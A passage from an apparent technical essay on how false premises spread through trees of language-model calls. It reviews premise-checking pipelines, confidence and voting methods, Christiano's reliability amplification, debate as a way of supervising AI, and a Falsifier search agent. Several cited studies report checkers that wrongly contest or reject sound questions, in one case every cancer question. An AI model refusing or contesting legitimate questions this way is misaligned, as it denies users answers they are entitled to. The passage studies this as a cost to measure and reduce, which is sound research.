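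The system answered only 28% of ordinary questions. It got 83% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything, but the number of right answers per 100 questions asked fell from 43 to about 23.

Sampling fails if all the samples accept the premise and agree on the answer. Similarly, many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark reply "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to introduce a test for language models. They take a question that a model got wrong, reword it without adding information, and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If the model ever gets it right, they call the error a semantic illusion, because the model had the knowledge but didn't apply it. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error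 a confabulation.

They then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing errors. The detection methods flagged replies that openly expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors, which a parent most needs to catch. The methods for reducing errors worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The rewordings have to keep the question's meaning, so they would also keep a false premise. A parent could expose that premise by making a larger change, such as replacing "Why did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?" with "How did falls compare in trial T?"

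*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows how weak agreement can be as a sign of truth. It measures semantic entropy, which puts samples with the same meaning into groups and computes

−Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of samples in each group. Five samples that all blame blood pressure for the falls have an entropy of 0. Five samples that give Hawking's age as 52, 52, 52, 47 and 55 have an entropy of about 0.95. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The AUROC was only 0.58, because the models repeated the misconceptions consistently.

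Using different models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

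The overlap isn't always this large. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions, and on none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models shared a convention or rule of thumb, such as the same wrong assumption in a chemistry calculation. These were ordinary questions, so the mistaken assumptions came from the models. A false-premise question gives every model the same mistaken assumption, which probably makes unanimous errors more common.

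### Using rough confidence to direct checks

Inaccurate confidence scores can still be useful if they rank answers well enough for the parent to check the ones most likely to be wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were often overconfident, but accuracy rose strongly with stated confidence, and the two were more closely related in reasoning models. When Cao and colleagues had ProbTree choose among answers at random instead of taking the highest-scoring one, its F1 scores on three datasets fell by 11 to 20 points. With LProp, the more certain half of one model's answers to the yes-or-no questions were right 94.6% of the time.

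A parent can use such numbers to decide whether to check an answer by re-asking. Suppose acting on a wrong answer is five times as bad as running a check, and the check always catches the error. Checking is then worthwhile if confidence is below 80%. A parent that mistakes the subcall's 0.9 for joint confidence skips the check, even though the correct figure of 0.54 is well below the threshold.

Separate figures also help the parent decide what to check. Confirming that trial T found fewer falls would raise the joint confidence from 0.54 to 0.9, while confirming only that blood pressure would explain such a result would raise it to 0.6. With three answers that share the premise, confirming the premise raises the chance that all are right from 44% to 73%, while confirming one answer given the premise raises it to only 49%. Asking "Why did trial T find fewer falls?" again produces another conditional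 answer and reveals little about whether the premise is true, which is the larger source of doubt.

Ranking answers by confidence can work for ordinary errors but fail for false premises. If token probabilities rank false-premise questions no better than chance, a parent that checks the least confident quarter of its subquestions will find about a quarter of the false premises, as it would by choosing subquestions at random.

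Wagner proposes scoring separately whether the question can be answered and whether the answer is right, and accepting an answer only if both scores are high enough. He trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to produce the first score. He then required the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and let through at most 50% of its wrong answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two-score system met both limits and kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the test, compared with 5 for a system with a single confidence threshold.

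Sixteen answers are a small sample, and the unanswerable questions in this test were unusually easy to recognise. A program that used only the words of each question, and no language model, separated them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the same kind of program on the CREPE questions. The result still supports scoring the premise separately, because a single threshold high enough to exclude bad questions also excluded most of the good answers.

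The parent could also show the answer to a fresh subcall as someone else's work and ask how likely it is to be true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from a user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero if the user supplied the answer but as high as 60% if the model did. The parent should include the question and state the premise, since a subcall given only "a smaller drop in blood pressure" has no claim about trial T to judge.

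### Christiano's reliability amplification

Another approach is to combine several unreliable calls into a single, more reliable one. Christiano proposed such a scheme, called reliability amplification, in 2016 because splitting tasks tends to multiply errors.

The scheme draws three agents from a population in which each has a small probability *ε* of being bad. They talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system then chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes. If exactly one agent is bad and the good ones can't recognise good proposals, the choice is random. The probability of a bad outcome is then about 3*ε* × 1/3 = *ε*, so three agents are no better than one. If the good agents always recognise each other's proposals, the scheme fails only when at least two agents are bad, which has probability

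3*ε*²(1 − *ε*) + *ε*³ ≈ 3*ε*².

With *ε* at 1%, this is about 0.03%.

Even in this best case, the starting error has to be small for the scheme to help. If a tree of ten calls raises the error rate tenfold before the scheme reduces it, an initial rate of 1% rises to about 10% and then falls to about 3%, which is worse than a single call. An initial rate of 0.1% rises to about 1% and falls to 0.03%, and repeating the process can then reduce it further. The break-even point is an initial rate of about a third of a per cent, well below the 2.5% rate of unflagged false premises used in the earlier examples.

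The calculation also assumes that bad agents occur independently. Christiano counts an agent as good only if it behaves well on every input, and treats failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. A question with a convincing false premise is such an input, so copies of one model can all fail on it, as they can in MAKER's voting.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. As the number of voters grows, the chance that a majority is wrong approaches the probability that circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. For false premises, that is the share that a copy of the model misses more than half the time. When circumstances only add some correlation, *n* voters are worth

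*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

independent ones, where *γ* is the correlation between their errors. With *γ* at 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Christiano's scheme has an advantage over simple voting because its agents talk before they vote, so one with evidence against a premise can show it to the others. But at least one agent has to find that evidence, and asking a model several times during a single line of reasoning is unlikely to produce it. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that answers collected this way share most of their earlier reasoning, so if that reasoning is wrong, all of them will be wrong.

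A parent could make independent errors more likely by giving the three calls different starting points. For the clinic, one call could receive the report on trial T, another the open question "How did falls compare in trial T?", and another the original "why" question. Using models from different providers may help less than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. It recommends using a small set of trusted examples to choose between a majority vote and methods that discount agreement among judges with similar errors. For a decomposition tree, those examples would have to include false-premise questions, because agents that rarely make the same arithmetic mistake may still accept the same false premises.

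## How well can premises be checked, and what do false alarms cost?

Confidence scores and votes mostly assess the answer rather than the premise. A system can also test the premise by writing out what a subquestion takes for granted and looking for evidence on each point. The standard method goes back to *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) describe it as a pipeline in which a model extracts the question's presuppositions, a fact-checker judges each one, usually against source documents, and the model then answers the question or corrects it.

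The premises extracted from "Why did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?" might be that trial T tested drug B, counted falls, and found fewer of them on drug B. A checker with the trial report would accept the first two and reject the last, and the subcall would reply that the trial found no difference. Kaplan's CO-OP made a similar check against a database, which either contained linguistics courses or didn't. A model that checks a premise against web pages rarely gets such a clear result, so it can reject a true premise. These false alarms got little attention until recently because researchers mostly tested such methods on false-premise questions.

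### Splitting a question into small assumptions

Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, had GPT-4o break each question into small assumptions. For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", it listed three: that the fault is a geological feature, that it can erupt, and that it has erupted at a known time. A model then checked each assumption using sentences from Wikipedia. It accepted the first and rejected the other two, since the San Andreas Fault isn't a volcano. A question passes only if all its assumptions do, and the average question had 4.7.

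The table compares this method with asking the model whether the whole question contains a false assumption. Both methods used the same retrieved sentences. The scores are accuracy for (QA)² (search-engine queries) and FalseQA (questions written by crowdworkers), and F1 for CREPE (Reddit questions).

| Dataset | GPT-4o, whole question | GPT-4o, small assumptions | Llama 3 70B, whole question | Llama 3 70B, small assumptions |
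|---|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | 76.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| CREPE | 69.2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| FalseQA | 83.9 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 85.4 |

Splitting helped the weaker model a good deal and made little difference to GPT-4o. Better evidence helped more. With evidence that people had picked for the (QA)² questions, the GPT-4o version's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 83.8%. About 24% of the errors that Wang and Blanco examined came from irrelevant evidence. For example, for "How to open the door in the house?", the search returned a definition of an open house, the event estate agents hold.

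In their error analysis, false alarms made up 52.5% of the errors on (QA)², 61.1% on CREPE and 87.5% on FalseQA. Since half of the questions in (QA)² and FalseQA are sound, we can estimate that the method rejected between 25% and 29% of the sound questions in each. Wang and Blanco suspect that FalseQA's sound questions look odd because its writers made them by editing nonsensical ones, for example by changing "What is the length of the air?" to "What is the length of the arm?"

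Some of the "false assumptions" in these datasets aren't presuppositions in the strict sense. Wang and Blanco give the example "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" The moon is visible by day, so the question has a true direct answer, though the false belief that the moon appears only at night probably prompted it. Correcting that belief helps a curious person, but a parent call in a decomposition tree needs only the explanation. For the parent's purposes, a subcall that rejected the question would be raising a false alarm.

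### What happens to sound questions

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen measured the effect on sound questions using four benchmarks, (QA)², CREPE, Cancer-Myth and Syn-QA². Cancer-Myth has questions built around common misconceptions about cancer, which doctors verified. Syn-QA² has synthetic pairs, in which changing one name turns a sound question into a false-premise question such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They compared answering directly with several versions of the pipeline, automatically tuned prompts, and fine-tuning. The models received no documents, the four most relevant passages, or all the passages collected for a question. Gemini could also search the web.

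Gemini 3 Flash graded every response from 1 to 5. A response to a false-premise question got a 5 if it corrected the premise clearly and accurately, and a response to a sound question got a 5 if it answered normally without attempting a correction. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models tested, which is a weakness, but its grades agreed well with those of three human annotators on every benchmark except Cancer-Myth, which the annotators didn't grade.

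In almost every setting, methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on sound ones. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash with web search. "Corrected" means a grade of 4 or 5 on a false-premise question, and "wrongly contested" means a 1 or 2 on a sound one.

| Benchmark | Corrected, answering directly | Corrected, pipeline | Wrongly contested, answering directly | Wrongly contested, pipeline |
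|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 30% | 67% | 0% | 37% |
| Syn-QA² | 89% | 93% | 9% | 23% |
| (QA)² | 84% | 89% | at most 1% | 8% |
| CREPE | 71% | 73% | 0% | 4% |

On three of the four benchmarks, the model already corrected most false premises without any prompting, so the pipeline could add little. Other methods did much worse on sound questions. When Gemini was asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a Cancer-Myth question contained a false assumption, with no documents, it corrected 92% of the false-premise questions but also contested 95% of the sound ones. A fine-tuned Qwen model contested every sound question in Cancer-Myth. It may have learned to reject any question about cancer, because all the cancer questions in its training data had false premises and the sound examples came from an unrelated reasoning benchmark.

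To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues skipped extraction and gave the fact-checker the correct list of premises. On Syn-QA², Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false premises but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. The small open models never accepted more than about 45% of the true ones. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini rejected 96% of the false premises and accepted 31% of the true ones, which is close to what it would score by rejecting everything. Letting it reason first often made it reject more true premises. With four passages from Syn-QA², reasoning cut its acceptance of true premises from 67.7% to 53.0%.

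Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject what they can't verify. The prompt may contribute to this because it allows only the words "true" and "false", so a checker that finds nothing about a premise has to guess. If the prompt also allowed "not established", the subcall could give a conditional answer and leave the parent to resolve the premise.

Wagner also found that prompting smaller models to check premises made them contest sound and false ones alike, with 57% false challenges. His internal-state classifier distinguished the two somewhat better, and using it to decide when to apply the prompt tripled the share of challenges that were right. Even so, on CREPE, the four of five models that stayed within his 15% limit on answering false-premise questions accepted only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

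### The 13% estimate

Most real questions are sound, so an overall score should give them more weight than these benchmarks do. To find out how much more, Wang and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They labelled 100 questions and judged about 13% to have false premises. If *V*_F and *V*_T are a method's average grades on false-premise and sound questions, its expected score is then

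0.13 × *V*_F + 0.87 × *V*_T.

By this measure, answering directly was the best method overall, and asking for a verdict on the whole question was the worst.

The 13% is a rough figure. With 100 questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21% from sampling error alone. A second annotator disagreed with the first on 15 questions, more than the 13 counted as having false premises. Wang and colleagues also left out questions they couldn't judge without special expertise, and they expect the share to be higher in medicine and law.

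Direct answering also doesn't always lead. In the published grades for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, averaged over the kinds of evidence, direct answering and a prompt tuned automatically on a mixture of false-premise and sound questions both score about 4.65. A prompt tuned only on false-premise questions contested about three quarters of the sound questions when the model lacked web search. Training data for a subcall meant to catch false premises should therefore include plenty of sound questions.

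### False alarms in a tree

A checker that wrongly rejects 23.7% of true premises, as Gemini did on Syn-QA², would reject about nine premises in a three-level tree of 39 sound subquestions with one premise each (39 × 0.237 ≈ 9.2). It would accept a single sound question about 76% of the time, but if its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts all 39 is about 1 in 38,000.

Wang and Blanco found 4.7 premises per question. With the same error rate for each premise, the checker would reject 72% of sound subquestions, or 28 of the 39. That is probably too pessimistic, since many small assumptions are as easy to check as "the San Andreas Fault is a geological feature". Still, to wrongly reject no more than 5% of such subquestions, a checker could misjudge only about 1% of true premises.

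False alarms also make the right objections harder to find. If 10% of the subquestions have false premises, the checker will on average catch 3.7 of these 3.9 and wrongly reject 8.3 of the other 35.1, so only 30% of its objections are right. A parent that has received several needless objections might start to ignore them all, including the right ones.

The checker's verdict is still informative if the parent treats it as evidence. Take the parent that is 60% confident that trial T found fewer falls. If the checker accepts the premise, the parent's confidence should rise to

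(0.6 × 0.763) / (0.6 × 0.763 + 0.4 × 0.063) ≈ 95%.

If the checker rejects the premise, the same calculation with 0.237 and 0.937 gives about 28%. That is high enough to justify opening the trial report, but not to conclude that the trial found no difference.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The weighted score penalizes a missed false premise and a needless correction equally, since either can lower a response by up to four grades. That may be fair for a chatbot, whose users don't like being corrected when they are right. But in a tree, a missed false premise can reverse the root answer, as it does for the clinic, while a false alarm may add only one subcall to recheck the premise.

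Let *π* be the share of subquestions with false premises, *g* the extra share of those that checking catches, and *f* the extra share of sound subquestions that it rejects. If a missed premise costs *M* and a false alarm costs *R*, checking is worthwhile when

*π* · *g* · *M* > (1 − *π*) · *f* · *R*.

On Cancer-Myth, Gemini's pipeline raised both the share of false premises caught and the share of true premises wrongly contested by 37 points. With *π* at 13%, missing a false premise would have to be about seven times as bad as a false alarm for the pipeline to be worth using. On Syn-QA², where those shares rose by 4 and 14 points respectively, it would have to be about 23 times as bad.

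The value of *M* depends on where the subquestion is. Suppose a wrong root answer is as bad as 100 needless rechecks, and the pass-through probability is 0.5 per level. An accepted false premise directly below the root is then as bad, on average, as 50 needless rechecks, and one three levels down is as bad as 12.5. With the Syn-QA² figure of 23, checking would be worthwhile near the root but not three levels down. If the pass-through probability were 0.92, checking would be worthwhile at all three levels.

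*R* is small only if a rejection leads to a recheck. Suppose trial T had found fewer falls, but the checker wrongly rejected that premise and the parent dropped the branch. The clinic would keep its older patients on drug A, and more of them would fall. When a rejection is final, a false alarm can do as much harm as a missed false premise, and the case for answering directly is much stronger.

The share of false premises among subquestions could also be quite different from 13%. It could be higher, because parent calls add guesses, as in the search for a film called *The Calamity Club*, and because subcalls pass false premises down to their own subquestions. It could be lower in a tree where most subquestions are about dates of birth. If the share were 40%, the Syn-QA² figure would fall from 23 to about 5, and if it were 3%, the figure would rise to about 113. Nobody seems to have measured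 this share, so a designer would have to estimate it by labeling a sample of subquestions from their own system.

When a checker returns a probability instead of a verdict, the designer can choose how sensitive to make it. Objecting is better when the probability that the premise is false exceeds *R* / (*R* + *M*), where *R* is the harm from rejecting a true premise and *M* is the harm from missing a false one. This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, but only about 2% if missing a false premise is 50 times as bad.

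### Who should check

Checking a premise in the subcall takes the least extra work, because the subcall is already researching the question and may find the contrary evidence anyway. But it can check only what its question contains. Separate checks also make a false alarm more likely when a whole branch inherits one premise. If all 13 subcalls in a branch independently check the same true premise, and each has a 23.7% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

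The parent can check the premise once, before it launches the branch, with a 24% chance of a false alarm. It may also be able to distinguish the user's details from those it added. The simplest check is to ask the open question before the "why" question, but nothing prompts a parent to do this if it already assumes that falls were reduced.

An opponent is a separate call whose job is to find fault, whether or not the parent has doubts. The idea is central to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for competing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, the second expert played a limited version of the opponent's role.

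Researchers studying the link between debate and factored cognition have disagreed about how much the judge may assume without checking. One hypothesis is that every question with a correct answer has a tree in which a human can verify each answer at the bottom, and can verify each higher answer given the ones below it. A proposed way to build such a tree is to ask for the best objection to an answer, then for the best objection to that objection, and so on. But a human can't verify that an objection is the best one. The defence is that the judge can assume it is, because a debater playing optimally would have raised any better objection.

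The reply is that the judge can't verify optimal play either, so these bottom answers don't meet the hypothesis's condition. The two sides came close to agreeing that the argument works if something else guarantees optimal play. Debate guarantees this when the players are perfect, but it may not with real models. If the opponent doesn't object to "trial T found fewer falls", the judge can rely on that silence only to the extent that the opponent would have found and reported the true result.

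An opponent can't refute a premise that nobody has evidence about, such as the claim that drug B works better in people over 95, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A judge who accepts every unrefuted premise will accept this one, while a judge who wants positive support will reject it along with many true premises whose support is hard to find, as the fact-checkers in Wang and colleagues' tests tended to do. A debater could defend the honest answer, that current evidence doesn't settle the matter, by challenging the other side to produce evidence.

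An opponent can also argue for a different conclusion without saying what is wrong with the original argument. In the clinic's case, it might argue at length for drug A and never mention trial T. The judge would then have two arguments to compare and still wouldn't know which premise to doubt. Some versions of debate deal with this by requiring each side to attack specific claims the other has made.

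### A falsifier that attacks the framing

Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, built an opponent of this kind for agents that search the web. The main agent, the Searcher, collects evidence and proposes candidate answers. At intervals, a separate Falsifier in a fresh context tries to refute each candidate. It receives the original question, a summary of the research so far and a list of conditions the answer must meet. It looks for contrary evidence first and returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", with the failed conditions, its sources and suggested searches.

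Its instructions don't force a choice between true and false. A candidate survives only with direct support for the key conditions, and incomplete evidence leads to "uncertain" instead of a rejection. They also tell the Falsifier to challenge the Searcher's framing where relevant, including wrong assumptions, an overly narrow search, and drift towards a related person or thing. This could catch mistakes that checking each subquestion on its own would miss. In the Camp David example, a Falsifier given the original question could notice that Nancy Reagan was the wrong president's wife. It probably wouldn't catch a false premise in the original question, because it judges the candidates against that question.

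In one example, the Searcher was trying to identify a company and had settled on Alibaba. The Falsifier found that Alibaba's listing year, its finance chief's background and the date of that person's appointment all failed to match. The Searcher then proposed the data-centre company VNET instead, checked the remaining conditions and returned the right answer.

Dou and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks, using Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as both Searcher and Falsifier. Adding the Falsifier without special training raised the average score from 51.8 to 55.5. Training the model on successful searches of this kind, and then with reinforcement learning, raised the average to 64.7. Removing the Falsifier from the trained system lowered the average to 52.8, but that drop may overstate the Falsifier's contribution because the Searcher had learned to rely on its reports.

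The gain before training was also uneven:

| Benchmark | Without Falsifier | With untrained Falsifier | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.7 | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| GAIA | 65.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | 62.6 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| xbench-2510 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| WideSearch-en | 53.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 |

More than half of the gain from the untrained Falsifier came from WideSearch-en, where questions require long lists of facts rather than one hard-to-find answer. The score on GAIA, a test of general assistants, fell by 2.9 points. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, the untrained Falsifier lowered the score on xbench-2510 from 51 to 48 and barely changed the score on DeepSearchQA. A Falsifier that sometimes made the Searcher drop a right answer would produce declines like these, though differences this small could also be chance. Dou and colleagues scored only the final answers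 and didn't count how many false assumptions the Falsifier caught or how many correct candidates it rejected, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.
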